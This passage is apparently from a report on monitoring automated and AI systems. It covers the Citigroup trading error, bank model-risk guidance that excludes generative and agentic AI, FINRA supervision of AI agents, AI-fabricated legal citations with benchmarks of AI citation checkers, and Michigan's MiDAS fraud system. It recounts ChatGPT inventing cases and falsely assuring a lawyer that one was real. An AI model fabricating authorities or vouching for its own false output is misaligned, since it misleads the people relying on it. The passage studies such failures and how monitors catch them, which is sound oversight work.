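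| Value of the whole basket | Hard | None in London | Nothing to trigger |

All the warnings appeared in a single pop-up with 711 lines, and the trader could see only 18 of them without scrolling. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft warnings, and overrode them without reading the whole list. A second box then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

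| What happened to the orders | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system rejected them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| They began to execute, then other controls suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
| They were still active when the trader cancelled the basket | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader noticed the mistake at 09:07 and cancelled the orders at 09:10:30, about 14 minutes after the selling began. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries. Within five minutes of the first sales, an index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4% from its previous close. The firm lost $48 million.

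The controls and the trader's cancellation together stopped 99.7% of the mistaken basket by value. The 0.3% that got through was still worth 24 times what the trader had meant to sell, even though 99.7% would look excellent as a recall figure.

### Hard blocks and dismissible warnings

The soft warnings were accurate, since the orders did exceed the limits. The PRA criticised the pop-up because traders could click through it easily, and a shorter list would surely have been better. But the second box was short and showed a total more than 3,000 times the intended amount, so a clearer display might not have been enough.

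The most important missing control was a hard block on the value of the whole basket. According to the FCA, this block would have cancelled every order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, and its limit was $4 billion when the error happened.

London had only the soft version, and the missing index price disabled it along with the trader's own check. The system could not calculate the value of the basket without that price, so it displayed a warning that the value could not be found, at the bottom of the list. The PRA noted that Citigroup tested its systems one at a time instead of following an order through all of them, which might have exposed gaps like this.

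The existing limits were also too loose. The 291 orders that passed the hard blocks had an average value of about $670 million, far more than the whole basket should have been worth. Another control, which suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived, suspended only eight orders. Citigroup had raised the control's threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

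Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup lowered the hard limit on a single order from $2 billion to $250 million, returned the price threshold to 5%, and set a $4 billion hard limit on baskets for London. It also added a hard block on orders above 95% of a stock's average daily volume.

Hard blocks also stop large orders that a trader intends, so a bank has to set them well above the size of its normal orders. On its own, the new basket limit would still allow a basket 68 times as large as the one the trader wanted. The other limits or a person reading the warnings must catch smaller mistakes.

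### Alerts that nobody acted on

Between 08:56:40 and 08:56:46, the execution system sent 284 alerts about orders worth more than $25 million each. The team that normally watched for them was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk eight minutes earlier. That desk did not escalate the alerts. When the market fell, its staff called other trading desks and read the newswires to find out why.

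A separate risk team used software that filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later when nobody had replied.

Citigroup sold an average of about $100 million of shares a minute, so a response to the first alerts within two minutes could have prevented most of the sales if the pace was fairly even. The later email could only help explain what had happened. The trader found the mistake by chance, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly.

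Citigroup had some warning that its alerts were a problem. In May 2018, an exchange rejected both halves of a paired trade because they were too large. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase but did not see the alert about the sale until the market had closed, and the firm lost $2.7 million. The monitoring system showed alerts in sequence without ranking them by size or urgency. The PRA also found that traders on another desk had changed a limit on order values 985 times in about a year without the required approval.

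The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million. Both amounts include a 30% discount for settling. The PRA accepted that the trader's mistake was the immediate cause, but held the firm responsible for controls that should have stopped it. The PRA's findings cover April 2018 to May 2022, so its fine was for years of weak controls as well as for the morning of the error.

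### The US market-access rule

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires controls before a trade. The SEC adopted it in 2010 for brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. The broker's controls must be reasonably designed to do two things:

- Prevent orders that would take the broker or a customer over a credit or capital threshold set in advance.
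- Reject orders that exceed appropriate limits on price or size, or that appear to be duplicates.

The broker can apply the price and size limits to single orders or to orders over a short period. Because the rule requires the broker to reject orders that exceed these limits, a warning that a trader can dismiss would probably not be enough. The British rules that Citigroup broke also require systems that prevent erroneous orders. The main difference is that the US rule is more specific about which checks must come first.

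The US rule also generally requires the broker to have direct and exclusive control of the safeguards, so it cannot simply leave them to a customer or software vendor. The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply. The same checks apply whether a person, a conventional algorithm or an AI agent created the order.

A rule that requires controls does not guarantee that they will work. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the underlying fault. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in 2013, in its first case under the rule.

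### How banks check their models

Limits on order size can catch errors that are obvious from a single number. Banks also rely on models whose mistakes are much harder to see, such as those that estimate whether a borrower will repay. US regulators call the danger of losing money through such models "model risk". In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on managing this risk. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted the guidance in 2017.

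The three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, keeps the main methods. A bank validates a model, normally before first using it, by examining its design, assumptions and data. It then monitors whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change. It also compares the model's predictions with what happened, which the guidance calls outcomes analysis.

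If a model gives each of 10,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, the bank should expect about 200 defaults. If the borrowers default independently, the number will be between about 173 and 227 in 95% of cases, so 260 defaults would be strong evidence that the model underestimates risk. But a recession can cause many borrowers to default together, which makes the range wider. The bank then has to work out how much of any excess over 200 comes from errors in the model.

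Outcomes analysis covers only the loans a bank makes. The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so a model that wrongly rejects reliable people can still look accurate. To check for this, a lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants its model would reject and see how many repay, though it would lose money on some of these loans.

The people who check a model need to be able to disagree with its developers, which SR 26-2 calls "effective challenge". This requires expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough influence to get the model changed. Independent criticism does little good if nobody has to act on it. At Citigroup in 2018, internal audit and the PRA had both raised concerns about trading controls, and the PRA found that the firm was too slow to deal with them.

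### What changed in 2026

The new guidance is shorter and leaves more decisions to each bank. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) compare it with the old text.

| Subject | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods in general | Only complex ones, and no simple arithmetic or fixed rules |
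| Which banks | No size threshold, except $1 billion in the FDIC's 2017 version | Most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets |
| Materiality | An important consideration, but with no method for judging it | Depends on the model's purpose and exposure |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Independence of validators | Detailed advice on reporting lines and pay | Rigour matters more than the bank's organisational structure |
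| Legal force | Non-binding, but linked to "supervisory expectations" | No enforceable standards |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

How much checking a model needs depends on its materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output affects the bank's business decisions, for example through the size of the loan portfolio it covers. Purpose is what the model is used for and how important that use is, so a model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement generally counts as riskier. For an immaterial model, the bank may only need to keep it on a list and watch for changes in its performance or importance.

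This approach puts effort where the bank has the most to lose. But the guidance defines model risk as adverse financial consequences, and a mistake can matter much more to a customer than to the bank. A model for small emergency loans might cover a tiny part of a bank's portfolio and still wrongly refuse thousands of people. Consumer law protects those applicants separately, but a bank that considered only its own losses could give the model too little attention.

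The guidance may still be relevant to a bank below the $30 billion mark if the bank uses many complex models or does unusual business. But a bank of any size can depart from it, because the agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they add that they may still act against violations of law, or against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner could not criticise a bank merely for skipping an annual review, but could act if the bank's neglect of its models amounted to an unsafe practice.

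### Where generative AI stands

Another footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other AI models.

Whether the guidance covers an output monitor depends on how the monitor is built. A statistical classifier that scores a chatbot's answers could be covered if it is complex enough. A set of fixed rules like the Duke sentinel's would not be, because it involves no statistical theory. A guardrail model built on a large language model would probably be excluded as generative AI. A bank could therefore take its monitor outside the guidance by replacing the classifier with a language model, even though the new monitor might be harder to validate.

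The footnote tells banks to use their ordinary risk management and governance practices to decide what controls generative and agentic AI systems need. Sullivan & Cromwell read this to mean that these systems remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. The American Banker opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* makes the same point and adds that other rules on how banks use AI outputs have not changed.

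According to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, the agencies were right to remove a framework that didn't suit language models, but wrong not to replace it. Banks still have a duty to test and monitor their AI, and examiners will ask how they do it, but each bank has to work out for itself how to comply. Another open question in the article is whether a bank could name the person accountable for each AI agent in its critical processes. Accountability is harder to assign when agents work in a chain, because one agent's mistake becomes the next one's input.

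Both positions seem right. The general duty exists, but it is much easier to enforce after a serious failure than before one, when nobody has specified how many misses are too many. Harker (2026) is more optimistic, arguing in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need. Regulators have started to use them, and PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a June Reuters report that they had begun asking about AI during routine examinations.

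In April, the agencies also promised a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the request would come "in the near future". CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) described it as still planned on July 9, and the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), a list that runs to December 2, does not include it.

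On November 4, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a framework for the agency's own examiners. The title uses a new term from a recent executive order, but the framework is about AI in general. The OCC (2026) says it applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. It advises examiners to consider the consequences of a failure rather than how sophisticated the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

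Some of the framework's suggestions would have been useful at Citigroup. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a person who supervises a system "on the loop" should have the authority and practical ability to intervene. Monitoring may need to cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. But the framework sets no binding standards or new expectations for banks. They can use it to anticipate what an OCC examiner may ask, but not to determine which answers are good enough.

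State regulators supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group has published its own questions and risk tiers for examiners (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). State attorneys general have urged Congress to reverse the agencies' approach of leaving agentic AI outside their guidance (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

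The general duty may also be getting harder to enforce. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, arguing that they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. This matters particularly for generative AI, because examiners depend more on their general powers if banks have no specific standard to meet.

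### What brokers must supervise

Brokers that use generative AI have somewhat more detailed advice. In December 2025, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers under the SEC's supervision, published its 2026 oversight report with a section on generative AI. The report creates no new obligations but explains how FINRA's existing rules apply.

The main rule is FINRA Rule 3110, which requires a firm to supervise its business with a system reasonably designed to achieve compliance with securities laws and FINRA's rules. If a firm uses AI as part of that system, for example to screen employees' emails for misconduct, its procedures should cover the AI's accuracy and reliability. FINRA suggests testing an AI system before use and monitoring its prompts and outputs afterwards. Firms can also keep logs, record which version of the model was used,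 and have people check outputs for errors and bias.

The report treats AI agents as a separate problem. Agents may act without a person's approval or go beyond what the user intended, and those that work in many steps can be hard to audit. FINRA suggests that firms limit what agents can do, track their actions and decide where a person must be involved.

Under Rule 2210, a qualified supervisor generally has to approve written material before a firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. Messages to fewer people count as correspondence, which the firm can often review afterwards. A chatbot's answer to one customer may therefore be correspondence, while a market summary that it sends to thousands would normally need approval first. This distinction works less well for chatbots than for letters written by employees, because a chatbot can give thousands of people the same bad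 advice in slightly different words.

### What a refused applicant must be told

A lender's duty to explain a refusal is much more specific than the guidance on models. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives a refused applicant the right to a statement of reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally requires a lender to notify a consumer of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. A lender that refuses credit must either give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them.

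The lender must name the specific factors that actually affected its decision, such as a short employment history or too much existing debt, but it does not have to explain how each one affected the result. "You did not meet our internal standards" and "your credit score was too low" are not specific enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to identify the agency that supplied the report and explain the applicant's right to a free copy and to dispute mistakes. If it used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

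Neither law has an exception for models that are difficult to explain. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said so in circulars in 2022 and 2023, and warned lenders not to pick the nearest reason from a sample form if it was not the real one. The circulars were only guidance, and the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. But the duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so withdrawing guidance does not remove it. In November 2025, the CFPB proposed to narrow other parts of Regulation B, including its treatment of policies that have discriminatory effects. Neither that proposal nor the OCC's withdrawal in April 2026 of its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models changed the rule on notices. In the European Union, the AI Act adds further duties for most credit scoring of individuals.

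Generative AI could give rejected applicants the wrong reason for the decision. A lender might use one model to score applications and a language model to write the refusal letters. The language model could write that the applicant's income was too low when the score actually fell because of missed payments. A monitor that reads only the letter would miss the error because the stated reason is specific and plausible. To catch it, the monitor would have to compare the letter with the factors that produced the score. An applicant given the wrong reason may spend months trying to fix the wrong problem, and the lender will have broken the law even if the refusal was justified.

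## Court filings: invented citations and the lawyer's duty to check

A language model used to draft a court filing may cite a case that does not exist, or attribute to a real case something the court never decided. Courts already had a rule that covers these errors, because whoever signs a filing is responsible for its contents, whatever tool wrote the draft. The signer is therefore responsible for monitoring the model's output.

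### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee during a flight (*Mata v. Avianca*, Southern District of New York, 2023). Avianca moved the case to federal court and asked the court to dismiss it. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had only a limited subscription for researching federal cases, so he used ChatGPT to research the response. ChatGPT invented at least six decisions and quotations from them. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the papers on March 1, 2023, without looking up the cases.

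Schwartz tried to verify one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT answered that it was. Because he used the same system to check its own output, the check had nearly all the same blind spots. The first check that worked came from the other side. On March 15, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find several of the cases.

The judge, P. Kevin Castel, ordered Mata's lawyers to produce the decisions. On April 25 they filed excerpts, which ChatGPT had also written. They did not begin to admit the truth until May 25, ten weeks after Avianca's warning.

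Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm jointly. He also made the lawyers write to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely credited with an opinion, enclosing the fake opinion (ABA Journal, *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*). Castel said he might not have sanctioned them if they had come clean early (Ambrogi, 2023, *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases*). Because he had raised the question of sanctions himself, he needed to find bad faith and not just carelessness. He found bad faith in their "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements. The lawyers' bigger mistake was to defend the cases after someone else had checked them, although lawyers often cite Mata as a warning to check citations.

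### The signer's duty

Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court filing certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that existing law or a serious argument for changing it supports the filing. FDLI's *Park v. Kim* explains how the federal appeals court in New York applied this rule in 2024 to a filing that cited an invented case. The court held that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on, and so confirm that those authorities exist.

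Lawyers remain responsible for a filing even when they delegate the reading. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes a court that told lawyers to review their subordinates' work before filing it, and made the lawyers and their firms pay the other side for the time spent finding the fabricated citations. A lawyer who receives a brief late may face a smaller penalty. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and accepted responsibility anyway.

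Lawyers must also check the output of specialist legal products. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, quotes a 2026 decision, *United States v. Farris*, about a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel. The court warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers".

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies lawyers' ethical duties to generative AI. It is advisory, and state authorities make the binding rules. Under the opinion, managing lawyers must set clear policies on AI, and the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task. That flexibility is sensible for a first summary of a client's emails but of little use for a court filing, where the lawyer has to review every citation before submitting it.

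Neither Rule 11 nor the opinion puts a duty on the company that makes the tool. A signer sees one filing at a time, but the maker could measure how often its product invents cases across thousands of users and notice if an update made the problem worse. US medical device manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries, but Rule 11 does not require anyone to count invented citations.

Court decisions are a poor substitute for such a count because nobody had identified the tool in about four-fifths of the 587 US entries involving lawyers that Vaquill examined. Customers can't rely on advertising either. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, reviewed vendors' marketing and thought that most vendors had overclaimed about hallucinations and later backtracked, according to beSpacific's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026).

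### What an English court asks of managers

The leading English decision is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In the first, a housing claim against a London council, the claimant's lawyers cited five authorities that did not exist. Regan (2025), in *The insider*, notes that there was no accepted explanation of their origin. The court still criticised the lawyers, because they should have checked the authorities whatever their source. In the second, a solicitor relied on research that his client had done with AI, and 18 of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist.

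The judges decided against contempt proceedings but referred the lawyers to their regulators. They also said that heads of chambers (the groups in which barristers practise), managing partners and regulators must take "practical and effective measures" to ensure that everyone providing legal services understands and meets their duties when using AI. *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (New Law Journal, 2025) reports that the court will ask in future hearings of this kind whether those leaders have done so. The judgment leaves the choice of measures to them, but a firm that only circulated a memo would struggle to call that effective if nobody had tested whether staff followed it.

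The problem continued after the warning. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in published judgments from 2026 that involved undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one of them, a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI system had invented.

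In another recent case, a senior Crown prosecutor cited a precedent that did not exist. It came from an AI response generated during an internet search, according to a Guardian report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). A policy that only lists approved chatbots would probably not prevent this, because people may not think of a web search as using AI.

### When a firm's own review fails

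On April 9, 2026, the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion in a bankruptcy case. The motion contained several inaccurate citations and misquoted the US Bankruptcy Code, according to The Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*. Opposing lawyers found the errors, and the firm apologised to the judge nine days after filing.

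Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing* quotes the firm's admission that staff had not followed its AI policy and that its separate procedure for reviewing citations had not caught the errors. The second failure is more worrying, because a firm should expect somebody to break an AI policy eventually, and a citation review is supposed to catch mistakes however they got into the draft.

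The Delaware judge Will dealt with a similar failure in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (2026), which Brinsa describes in detail in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. Richard Rollo, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft and condense a brief. He had a junior lawyer and a paralegal check the citations, then filed the brief without reviewing their work. The brief cited real cases, but some of its quotations and legal propositions were made up.

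The opposing side reported the errors to the court in January 2026. The next day, Rollo filed a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. A program that checked only for invented cases or false quotations would not have flagged the corrected brief.

In July, Will ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 himself but did not penalize the firm. Under Rule 11, a firm shares responsibility for a lawyer's violation unless there are exceptional circumstances. Will found such circumstances because the firm had required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and more than 200 employees had completed its training.

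This gives firms a good reason to write policies and train people, but it may also tempt them to do what will look best afterwards rather than what catches the most errors. A firm could test its review by planting a few false citations in drafts and counting how many the reviewers find. Neither case shows that AI policies are useless, because errors that firms correct before filing don't appear in court decisions.

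In all three American cases, the opposing lawyers found the mistakes. They have a strong incentive to look, and courts sometimes award fees for that work. People whose benefits depend on an AI system's decision often have nobody with a similar incentive to look for mistakes in it.

### What a citation check can establish

A full citation check must establish, in order, whether the case exists, whether the quotation is accurate, whether the case supports the point, and whether it is still good law. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026) describes tools for some of these steps, writing for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs the free case database CourtListener. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, measured how well AI agents did on most of them. They inserted errors into excerpts from real appeal briefs, added AI-written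 summaries of cases, and let the agents search legal databases and the web.

| Question | How to answer it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Look up the citation in a database | Some real cases are missing from free databases |
| Is the quotation accurate? | Search the text of the decision | Some copies have no usable text |
| Does the case support the point? | Read the relevant part | Similar subject matter can hide a false claim |
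| Is it still good law? | Use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a case | The established services require a subscription |

CourtListener's bulk checker compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it cannot find. A flag does not prove that a case is invented. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 correct citations that the CourtListener lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of these, and GPT-5, which more often tried other sources, wrongly flagged 25.0%. A successful lookup proves little unless the case name also matches, because the volume and page may belong to a different case.

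GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references, partly because many page numbers are available only in commercial databases. Overall, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its flags were correct. Claude Code, a coding agent running Opus 4.8, found 62.8% of the errors, and 76.1% of its flags were correct. The share of correct flags would probably be lower on real briefs, because Liu and colleagues put errors into half of the brief excerpts.

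Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, concentrated on the third question. Models were given a passage and the text of the cited source, and had to decide whether the source supported the passage. When Verma replaced the citation with one from an unrelated document, the models detected the error 93–100% of the time. When only the page number was wrong, they detected it 37–61% of the time in court opinions and 52–83% in briefs. They tended to accept a wrong page because it was on the same topic.

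Some of these misses may not be real, since legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with Verma's labels only 84–88% of the time. A wrong page number is also a minor mistake if the right page is nearby. But a model that accepts the wrong page because that page mentions the right subject could accept a misrepresented case for the same reason.

Suppose a brief has 50 citations, one of which points to the wrong page. At the rates Verma measured on briefs, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have an 83% chance of catching the error and would raise about six false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 would have a 54% chance and would raise about three. Six false alarms per brief would add little work for a lawyer, who has to read the cases anyway, but much more for a court clerk screening hundreds of briefs.

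None of these tests shows whether a case is still good law. The Free Law Project is building a free citator, but for now lawyers need a commercial one. Hicks also cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that later courts had set aside. The same research found models dropping a client's best argument, a fault that no citation check can detect.

Court rules may require only part of this work. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a 2026 state rule requiring filers to verify that authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer could read that as covering the first two questions but not the third, although Rule 11 and its state equivalents still apply to unsupported arguments.

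### How often the tools invent cases

The best-known test of legal research products is by Magesh and colleagues, who tested LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters products in 2024 and published the results in 2025. UNC Law Library reports that they found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. Their definition of hallucination included wrong answers and answers whose sources did not support them, so the figures do not mean that a third of the citations were invented. The products have since changed, and the rates are now mainly of historical interest.

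Liu and colleagues' newer test is only partly comparable, because it covers general chatbots and counts a citation as false only if it matches no real case or carries the wrong name. They gave 92 drafting tasks to eight ChatGPT models that had each been the free default, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were false, compared with 1.23% from the best GPT-4o version in mid-2024 and 6.57% from GPT-5.1.

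Even a low error rate per citation can put false citations in many documents. If errors were independent, a brief with 20 citations would have a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the lowest rate and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's rate. Newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were less famous, so they take longer to check. GPT-5.1 is about a year old, so these results don't show how often the latest models invent cases.

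### Errors in judges' own orders

Courts rely on judges as a last check on invented citations, but judges can miss them too. In June 2025, a Georgia appeals court cancelled an order in a divorce case because the trial judge had sided with a party who cited cases that did not exist. *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* (Belanger, 2025) describes it as apparently the first ruling of its kind. The winning party's lawyer appears to have drafted the order for the judge to sign, a common practice in busy state courts. This practice saves time, but it allows a false citation to pass from a filing into a ruling without anybody looking up the case.

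The next month, two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew decisions that contained serious errors. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, Neals explained that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate that a law clerk had used Perplexity. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review. Neals replaced his spoken ban on generative AI with a written policy. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review each draft, with printed copies of the cited cases attached.

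The printed copies are the more useful change, because a clerk cannot print a case that does not exist. The federal courts' administrative office also issued interim guidance in July 2025 that advises judges and staff to verify AI output independently and encourages courts to adopt their own policies. A litigant cannot seek Rule 11 sanctions against a judge, so the main remedy is an appeal, which takes time and money.

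### Whether sanctions deter

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin's database contained 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026. Of these, 462 were from the first quarter of the year, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth to that date. The decline suggests some improvement, but the numbers have important limits.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which the court did not confirm the use of AI. It omits errors that nobody noticed or that lawyers quietly corrected. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. Recent quarters are also incomplete, because some decisions are added late. The list grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, and at most 117 of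 those can date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 were older decisions.

Charlotin credits the decline mainly to better AI tools rather than sanctions. He also sells a citation checker, but his view that hallucinations are not a major problem is unlikely to help him sell it. Another possible explanation is that errors have become harder to find. In *A Ceaseless Struggle*, Calvert (2026) quotes a federal appeals court's observation in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. These errors are less likely to reach the database than a citation to a case that nobody can locate.

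The figures for lawyers are less encouraging. Vaquill counted 4 US entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October, all after Mata had made the risk famous. But lawyers' use of AI also grew quickly, so the share of AI-assisted filings with invented citations may have fallen. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there are.

The penalties may be too small and uncertain to change lawyers' behaviour much. Only 158 of the 587 US lawyer entries include a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. A proper check might take two hours of a lawyer's time, worth $600. In that case, a lawyer who cared only about a $3,000 penalty would save money on average by skipping the check, unless the chance of being penalised was above 20%. Embarrassment and the loss of clients probably matter more than the fine.

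Outcomes also vary widely. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes an appeals court that only reminded a lawyer to take care, over the objection of a judge who wanted sanctions. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a case as a sanction, then ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations.

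Courts are more consistent about dishonesty. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. The court wrote that an early admission and apology might have led to a lighter penalty, much as Castel had in *Mata*. Such leniency gives lawyers a strong reason to admit mistakes, but it may weaken their incentive to check filings beforehand, because they have less to fear from a mistake. I expect sanctions to deter cover-ups more than careless filing. A better test would compare similar courts before and after some of them raised their penalties.

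Professional discipline does not apply to most of the people involved. Of the 1,492 US entries in October, 885 concerned people representing themselves, who have no law licence and often no subscription to a legal database. Courts can fine them or dismiss their claims, but many of these litigants do not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Liu and colleagues recommend clearer warnings and free access to case law. They point to Canada, where one tribunal noted that a simple search of a free national database is enough to check whether a case exists.

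## Benefit decisions: Michigan's fraud system and US federal rules

Unlike a court filing, a benefit decision often has no opposing lawyer to check it. Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find suspicious claims, decide whether the claimant had committed fraud, and collect the money.

MiDAS followed "logic trees", fixed chains of if-then rules that the agency had supplied, and did not learn from data. In its December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by Fast Enterprises LLC and CSG Government*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The case is still relevant to AI because the worst failures were in how the agency used the program's outputs and ignored signs that they were wrong.

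### From a mismatch to an accusation

Under Michigan law, fraud required both an overpayment and an intentional misrepresentation. MiDAS could find signs of an overpayment but could not judge intent.

Claimants reported to the agency every two weeks, but employers reported wages quarterly. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, MiDAS divided the quarter's wages equally across its 13 weeks, a method called income spreading. A dissenting judge in a later appeal, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw), gives the example of a woman who receives benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS would count $100 of those wages in every week of the quarter, so her January benefits would look improper.

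Something similar seems to have happened to Khadija Cole. The agency found that she had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks, and demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay an $18,824 penalty. A simple output monitor could have held back any accusation based on identical weekly wages until an employer confirmed them.

After flagging a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, and the response determined the result. One question was whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and the next was "Why do you believe you were entitled to benefits?", with eight possible answers.

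| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| No reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post | Fraud |
| "I needed the money", or someone else had filed or reported for the claimant | Fraud, even if the claimant denied giving false information intentionally |
| One of four answers about a mistake or misunderstanding over pay | Repayment, but no fraud |
| "Other" | The case left the automatic process |

None of the form's answers let claimants say they had met the conditions for benefits, and the form did not explain what the agency suspected.

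Many people never saw the form. According to the district court's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class*, MiDAS posted it to some claimants' online accounts and sent them a generic email that did not mention fraud. It mailed the form to others at their last known address, even if earlier letters sent there had been returned. MiDAS also searched six years of old claims, so many of the people it contacted had long since stopped receiving benefits. The US Department of Labor found that most of the fraud decisions it reviewed resulted from a failure to reply.

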